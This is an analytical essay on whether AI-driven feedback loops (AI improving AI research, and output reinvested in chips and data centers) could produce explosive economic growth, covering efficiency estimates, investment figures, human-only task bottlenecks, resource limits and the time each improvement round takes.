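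| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 9% a point | Loop strength at 3% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

With the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own figure for productivity, the loop would already sustain itself. With the lower productivity figure, it falls far short in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster recently than the threefold growth the model assumes, which would make r lower and the loop weaker. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The estimate suggests that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet, but it is weaker evidence of exactly how far the loop is from the threshold.

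The strength of the loop can also change as AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computing an AI model needs, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even eliminating it would cut the total by only half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful, in which case c would be smaller when computing power stops growing.

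On the other hand, more capable AI may add more research effort per point than earlier AI did. Cunningham and colleagues think this has been happening. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about obstacles several times during its assessment.

The staff polls suggest a stronger loop, if they are reliable. People using Anthropic's newest internal model reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this doubled research effort, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as the new model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. A randomized trial that gave researchers models of different capability could measure the gain directly instead of relying on staff impressions.

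## Does output turn into more AI workers?

Higher income once increased the population through more marriages, more births and fewer deaths, though the additional babies took more than ten years to become workers. Nobody had to plan this or expect a profit. AI labor, by contrast, grows only when someone buys chips, buildings and electricity, or finds a way to get more work out of existing chips.

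Companies can add AI labor much faster than families can raise children. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But companies build them only if they expect the extra AI labor to earn more than it costs, so the link from output to more AI workers also depends on those expectations.

### Computing power times efficiency

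The amount of AI labor is roughly the product of two quantities, as in Ord's model of the software loop:

effective AI labor = computing power × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much work of a given quality the software does with each unit of computing power. If computing power doubles and efficiency triples, companies can run six times as many AI workers of the same ability.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that by early 2026, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. Epoch AI also reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will slow to about the same rate.

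AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York State. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows roughly 40% a year. These figures are Epoch's estimates and rely partly on company disclosures.

The number of AI workers may have grown faster than computing power. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, both of which are much better in newer chips. Allowing for this, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

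Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. One study found gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The two estimates that cover every stage of making a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold, while the lower ones cover only the main stage of training. For example, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

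The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so the larger drops are a poor measure of efficiency.

Computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the range from 1.5 to 10 implies that effective AI labor grows about 4- to 25-fold a year. This assumes that savings in training carry over to running the models, but they may carry over only in part. Still, even the lowest rate is far above the 2 or 3% a year at which human populations can grow.

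### Is output driving the growth?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies forecast that they will spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026. Both the quarterly total and the forecasts include some investment that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

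World output grows by about 3% a year, too slowly to explain an 84% rise in investment. The share of output going to AI must be rising, as it has in the US. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts investment in computing infrastructure at about 1.5% of US output in early 2026, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The AI part of that investment was about 0.8% of output.

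The companies' accounts show a similar change. In the first nine months of 2026, the same four companies invested $496.7 billion, 93% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The cash their operations generated rose by only 24%, to $498 billion, so investment went from 64% of that cash to almost all of it. On a logarithmic scale, growth in cash explains about a third of the rise in investment, and the larger share of cash invested explains the rest. Much of the cash came from advertising and shopping rather than AI.

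Part of the money used to go to shareholders. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Once a company has stopped its buybacks, it can't free up any more money this way.

Spending on AI can grow much faster than output for some years, but not indefinitely, because its share of output can't exceed 100%. Suppose spending starts at 1% of output and grows by 50% a year, while output grows by 3%. The share then rises by about 46% a year. It reaches 2.1% after two years and 4.5% after four, passes 10% a little after six, and would pass 100% after about twelve. If the share levels off at 10%, growth in spending drops from 50% a year to 3%, unless output has started to grow faster.

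Fernald and Jones explained US growth since 1950 in much the same way, by a rise in the share of workers doing research, which cannot continue forever. The AI boom could end differently if AI raises output growth before the share of output spent on AI levels off. If output were growing by 20% a year at that point, AI spending at a constant 10% of output would also grow by 20% a year. The rising share of spending gives the feedback loop a few years to start working, but it is not evidence that the loop already works.

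### What if the share stopped rising?

AI labor could keep growing quickly for a while even if the share of output spent on it stayed constant, because chips and software improve. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If the total computing power of new chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on them must be growing by nearly 70%. If spending grew by only 3% a year, that computing power would still grow by 53%.

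The table multiplies growth in computing power by growth in efficiency to give yearly growth in effective AI labor. The middle column shows what happens at a constant share of output, once the total stock of chips is growing as fast as sales.

| Efficiency gain per year | Recent pace (computing grows 2.5-fold) | Constant share of output (1.53-fold) | No additional computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
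| 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 3-fold |
| 10-fold | 25-fold | 15-fold | 10-fold |

The figures in the last two columns are probably too high, because slower growth in computing power could also slow efficiency gains, especially if efficiency improves faster for large models than for small ones. Bloom and colleagues also found that it has taken more and more researchers to keep improving chips, and a constant share of a slowly growing economy might not pay for enough of them.

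Most of the growth in the middle column comes from better technology, since growth in output adds only 3% a year. But output could still restore the feedback if AI made it grow faster. In a Malthusian economy, 1% more output eventually supported 1% more people. Cunningham and colleagues similarly assume that 1% more output pays for 1% more new computing power. This seems reasonable if the share of output spent on computing and the price of computing stay constant, and the response would take years rather than generations. Nobody has yet observed this response in the economy as a whole, because output has grown too little to distinguish its effect from that of the rising share.

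The evidence is better at the level of companies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that leading AI developers have multiplied their computing power by about 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by about 4 to 5. It takes this as a sign that a loop is already running, in which companies spend revenue on chips and the chips bring in more revenue. At the midpoints of these ranges, revenue per unit of computing power rose by nearly 30% a year.

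With the threefold revenue growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, revenue per unit of computing power would instead have fallen by about 14% a year. But the price of a given amount of chip performance fell by about a third each year, so buying chips could still have become more profitable. This comparison leaves out the cost of electricity, buildings and staff, and the revenue figures come largely from the companies themselves.

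Fast-growing revenue doesn't show that the loop between revenue and chips pays for itself, because outside investors still cover most of what AI developers spend. Revenue can also grow while total output stays the same, if customers buy AI services instead of something else. The loop could therefore make a few companies much larger while adding little to total output.

### What could weaken the link

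Investors will stop paying for more AI labor if they expect it to earn less than it costs. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker. Such a chip could earn $20 an hour or more, so companies would want many more. But if AI can work only on computers, each customer may eventually have a hundred expert assistants checking every small decision, and another one would be worth less than $2 an hour.

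Rapid progress in chips also hurts the owners of existing ones. Performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, so a new chip offers about five times as much performance for the money as one from four years earlier. Competitors who buy later can charge less, so a chip has to earn back most of its cost within a few years.

Investors have already become more cautious. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash on operations and investment than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. After the results, the four largest data-center operators lost nearly $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Alphabet's managers acknowledged that AI answers do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search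 links.

Demand has stayed strong, however. In the same quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Both are company figures that include services other than AI. Bank of America expects the largest operators to invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. They would need to borrow the difference or sell shares, which they could do for a few years if lenders expect AI to pay off. If lenders change their minds, investment could fall even while output is growing.

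Sometimes companies have the money but cannot build fast enough. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-center capacity late. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is starting to limit how much companies can build. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. In the short run, higher spending may raise the price of memory more than it increases the number of chips.

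A shortage of chips gives companies more reason to improve their software. Epoch AI expects one soon, especially for agents that work through long documents and tasks, and thinks it may lead developers to concentrate on running models more efficiently. Slower growth in computing power might therefore speed up efficiency gains, at least for running existing models. A shortage is harder to work around when developing better models, because that takes experiments, which also need chips.

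Governments can also break the link between a country's output and its AI labor, whereas no comparable policy could have stopped a premodern harvest from feeding more children. China has the world's second-largest economy, but only about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with 72% to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. One reason is US export controls, which keep the most advanced chips out of China and limit what Chinese companies can make themselves. Somala estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

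### Could higher income reduce AI investment?

Rising income once raised births and later lowered them. The main explanations for that reversal do not apply well to AI. Raising a child takes parents' time, which becomes more expensive as wages rise. Buying a chip takes hardly any time, and higher wages make it more profitable to use AI instead of workers.

In Galor and Weil's model, parents have fewer children because they must pay for each child's schooling separately. But a company pays to train an AI model once, however many copies it runs, because what the model has learned is nonrival. The company may run fewer copies for a time to train a better model, but it can then run many copies of the better one.

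Falling returns resemble Malthus's theory more than they resemble the demographic transition. As AI labor becomes plentiful, the revenue from another chip could fall until it only covers the chip's cost, much as extra workers brought a village's income back to its old level. Investment would then stop expanding until better technology made AI labor more valuable or cheaper. That would limit how much AI labor a given technology can support, but higher income would not itself discourage investment the way it came to discourage births during the demographic transition.

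Politics seems a more likely source of a true reversal. Rich people may care less about another rise in income than about job security, avoiding dangerous technology or keeping data centers away from their homes. They could vote for limits on AI that poorer voters would reject. Owners of AI companies might also spend their profits instead of reinvesting them. Both are guesses, and in 2026 investment was rising fastest in one of the world's richest countries.

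Competition would make such a reversal harder to sustain. If ten countries start with equal amounts of AI labor, and nine stop adding to it while the tenth doubles its own every year, the tenth will have 64% of the total after four years. Groups with large families could reverse a fall in population in the same way, but they would need generations. An agreement among all the countries able to build AI could prevent one of them from expanding like this, whereas a limit in one country would mostly change where the AI labor is.

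There is no known reason for AI investment to fall as income rises, apart from people choosing to restrict it. But this is only weak evidence that none will appear. When Malthus published his essay in 1798, English births were still rising, and fertility didn't begin its lasting decline until more than seventy years later.

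## Human-only tasks, scarce resources and the time each round takes

Companies might keep turning output into AI workers but gain less from each new one because something else has become scarce, most likely human work, natural resources or time.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose AI can do 90% of an economy's tasks and only people can do the rest. X is the amount of work that AI does, and H is the amount that people do. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, output might follow the formula

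Y = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/H)

The number of people no longer rises with output, so H stays at 1. The table shows what happens as AI does more work, assuming each kind of work earns what it adds to output.

| AI work (X) | Output | People's share of income | Total earnings of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 0.1 |

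Output never exceeds 10, however much work AI does. A more immediate problem for the loop, shown in the last column, is that a hundred times as much AI work earns less in total than the original amount did, because its price has fallen by more than 99%. Companies would stop adding AI workers long before reaching a hundredfold increase unless the cost of building and running them had fallen by almost as much as the price of their work.

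People end up with 92% of the income for doing 10% of the tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease: as some things become cheap, spending shifts toward whatever is still slow to produce. Aghion and colleagues used this idea as the basis for their warning about essential things that are hard to improve. In their model, even nearly complete automation of production can lead to steady growth instead of an explosion, as Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*.

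Explosive growth is still possible for a while under this cap. An economy growing by 30% a year takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, so it could grow that fast for several years before the human-only tasks slowed it.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though a computer can do them almost instantly.

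*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures the effect by dividing work in key US sectors into tasks. It finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, 23 years after a machine takes over a task, the task is done about twice as productively as people would have done it. The gains from past automation therefore came slowly. Automation still accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

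These figures are preliminary. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison. The accounting also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption, in the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that the tasks companies automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs.

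Their forecasts vary widely. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an early version had output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor reports that figure in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier. Economists who agree that weak links matter can therefore still disagree greatly about growth if they differ on how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

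Davidson and colleagues make the same point in reply to the weak-link argument. Their six-year simulation left out bottlenecks, but they find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The formula above gives a sense of how fast. If the share of human-only tasks falls from 10% to 5% and everyone moves to the tasks that remain, each of those tasks gets twice as much human work, and the cap rises from 10 to 1/(0.05/2), or 40.

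In general, halving the human share quadruples the cap. For the cap to rise by 30% a year, the human share has to fall by about 12% a year, which means halving roughly every five years. That would produce fast but steady growth once AI work is plentiful. For growth to keep accelerating, the share has to shrink by a larger percentage each year, or reach zero.

The reply is convincing for tasks that people do only because machines cannot do them yet. It is weaker for tasks that stay human because customers want a person or the law requires one, since better AI does not remove those reasons. Essential human tasks therefore cap output if the set of them stays fixed, and delay the acceleration if it shrinks.

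### If research still needs people

Almeida and colleagues argue that an AI growth explosion is not imminent. They set aside AI that can do everything people do as science fiction, and examine AI that helps human researchers. In one of their three models, general knowledge (A) and AI knowledge (S) each make research on the other more productive. With R for the number of human researchers in each field, the equations are

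Ȧ/A = (S·R)^0.8 / A^3.1

Ṡ/S = (A·R)^0.8 / S^0.4

The exponents 3.1 and 0.4 come from estimates by Bloom and colleagues for the US economy and the semiconductor industry. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general knowledge eventually grows by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. If AI knowledge never improved, general knowledge would grow by only 0.26% a year under the first equation. Improvements in AI thus make general knowledge grow about six times as fast, but they don't make its growth accelerate.

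In this model, lasting growth still depends on population. Almeida and colleagues report that if the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year, the same rates would become −1.6% and −5.2%. These negative rates cannot be right as forecasts. Everything on the right side of both equations is positive, so knowledge can only grow, and its growth rate would fall toward zero.

They also simulate the path to the long run, using US population projections. AI knowledge grows explosively at first, but in one simulation this lasts only about ten years. Without a growing population, growth explodes only if existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier, which they consider unlikely. They cite one study, by Klüppel and Knott, that finds this effect in US research, but most evidence suggests the opposite.

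Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI knowledge helps with general research but not directly with AI research. If S also multiplied the researchers in the second equation, its exponent there would be positive (0.8 − 0.4), and AI progress would accelerate even with a constant number of people. The assumption was easier to defend in January 2024 than it is now, when AI systems do much of the work of AI research.

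The number of researchers, R, also grows only as fast as the population, and long-run growth rates in these equations are proportional to growth in R. Almeida and colleagues therefore make a good case that AI tools cannot restore the loop while human researchers remain essential. They do not test what happens if AI labor replaces the researchers. If AI workers counted as researchers and their number grew by 10% a year, general knowledge would grow by about 16% a year with the same exponents.

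*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, a shorter version of their argument, adds that AI could make research less productive by creating more routine data checking or by flooding science with results that nobody can reproduce. Either would reduce the benefit of adding AI researchers, though neither effect alone looks large enough to rule out acceleration.

### Land, energy and materials

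AI workers need electricity, metals and space for computers, though not farmland. These resources could limit growth more than their small share of income today suggests, because that share reflects how scarce they are with today's quantities of labor and machines. For example, a company may spend far more on chips than on electricity, but it can't run the chips without electricity.

The table compares two economies in which a fixed resource initially earns 5% of income. In the first, that share never changes, as with land in Kremer's production formula. In the second, the resource is a poor substitute for everything else, as human work was in the earlier example.

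| All other inputs | Output if the share stays at 5% | Output if substitution is poor | The resource's share in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 20 | 98% |

The two economies look identical at the start, so we cannot tell from today's 5% which one we live in. In the first, the resource slows growth slightly but never stops it. In the second, output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level, which an economy growing by 30% a year would reach in about eleven years.

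Land had a much larger share of income in the Malthusian economy, around a third by Kremer's estimate, but it did not cap output in his formula. Scarce land kept people poor, but the population still grew as farming improved. In an economy full of AI workers, the owners of scarce land and energy could collect most of the gains.

Inventions can also make a resource less important, as coal did with land in England. In the second economy, learning to get the same output from half as much of the resource would raise the cap from 20 to 40. AI researchers might find many such improvements, but they would have to keep pace with growth. An economy takes about 350 years to become a thousand times as large at 2% annual growth, but only 26 years at 30%. At the faster rate, even a thousandfold reserve of energy would last only about a generation without better efficiency.

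Ord considers much more distant limits. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and travel time would slow expansion beyond it. The volume within reach could grow only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion at a constant speed, it would be growing by about 0.3% a year. The economy might be enormous by then, but its growth rate would have stopped rising long before.

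Progress in AI could stop well short of those limits. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use that chip inefficiently. Some knowledge may also be missing from any data that AI systems can collect in time. Growth can still accelerate at first despite such resource and technical limits, but they restrict how far it can go. A new kind of chip or energy source could move them.

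### The time each round takes

Kremer's equations no longer reach infinity at a finite date if there is a fixed delay before ideas come into use. Ord calls the time each round of a feedback loop takes its "generation time", and shows that the same is true of any loop whose generation time cannot fall below some minimum, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

Growth can still be super-exponential. In Roodman's simple economy, technology rose from 1 to 2, 6 and 42 over three generations, and would reach 1,806 in the next. The percentage growth rate rises every generation, but technology remains finite after any number of generations. If the same rule worked continuously, technology would reach infinity after one generation.

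Output or capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

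Rounds can shrink toward zero and still add up to an unlimited amount of time. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years, but the total keeps growing without limit, so no improvement per round is large enough to reach infinity in finite time. If they take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months, and even adding the same small amount in each round leads to infinity within that time.

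Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. A minimum round length would rule out a Type II explosion, which reaches infinity, but not a Type I explosion like the one in Lee's population model. Ord finds that the Type I explosion, a narrow special case among continuous equations, becomes the normal form of super-exponential growth once rounds take time.

Each round of the old loop took a human generation, about 25 years, and no invention made children grow up much faster. In Ord's examples of rounds for AI, an agent can improve the software around its own model in seconds, a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Companies need up to two years to build a large data center. An economy that depends on all of these can improve its software quickly but still has to wait years for the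 hardware.

The shortest rounds also improve only a small part of the system. An agent can rewrite its own tools a thousand times in a day, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. To improve the model, it needs training runs and experiments, which better software can shorten but probably not make instant.

Suppose each round makes AI 50% more capable. If a round takes a year, capability grows by 50% a year. If AI gradually shortens the round to a minimum of one month, growth accelerates until capability rises about 130-fold a year. Growth then stays at that rate, and later slows as AI approaches some technical limit. Ord considers a sequence like this plausible. If each round also brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating even after rounds stopped getting shorter.

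Adding AI researchers does not necessarily shorten the rounds. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time. If a project needs 1,000 months of work, 10 of which have to happen one after another, a hundred researchers would finish it in about 20 months and a thousand in about 11, but even a million would need 10. Faster computers could shorten those 10 months by making each AI researcher think faster, but they would not speed up a physical test.

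Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably later than standard models imply. Ord warns against treating finite growth as safe or manageable. If AI made AI research ten times as fast but the pace never accelerated further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

Recent growth rates cannot show whether capability would become infinite at some future date. If it grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in that pattern, it would still be finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in those times would show that the loop was speeding up, and the point at which they stopped falling would be a better guide to its eventual pace than the growth rate alone.
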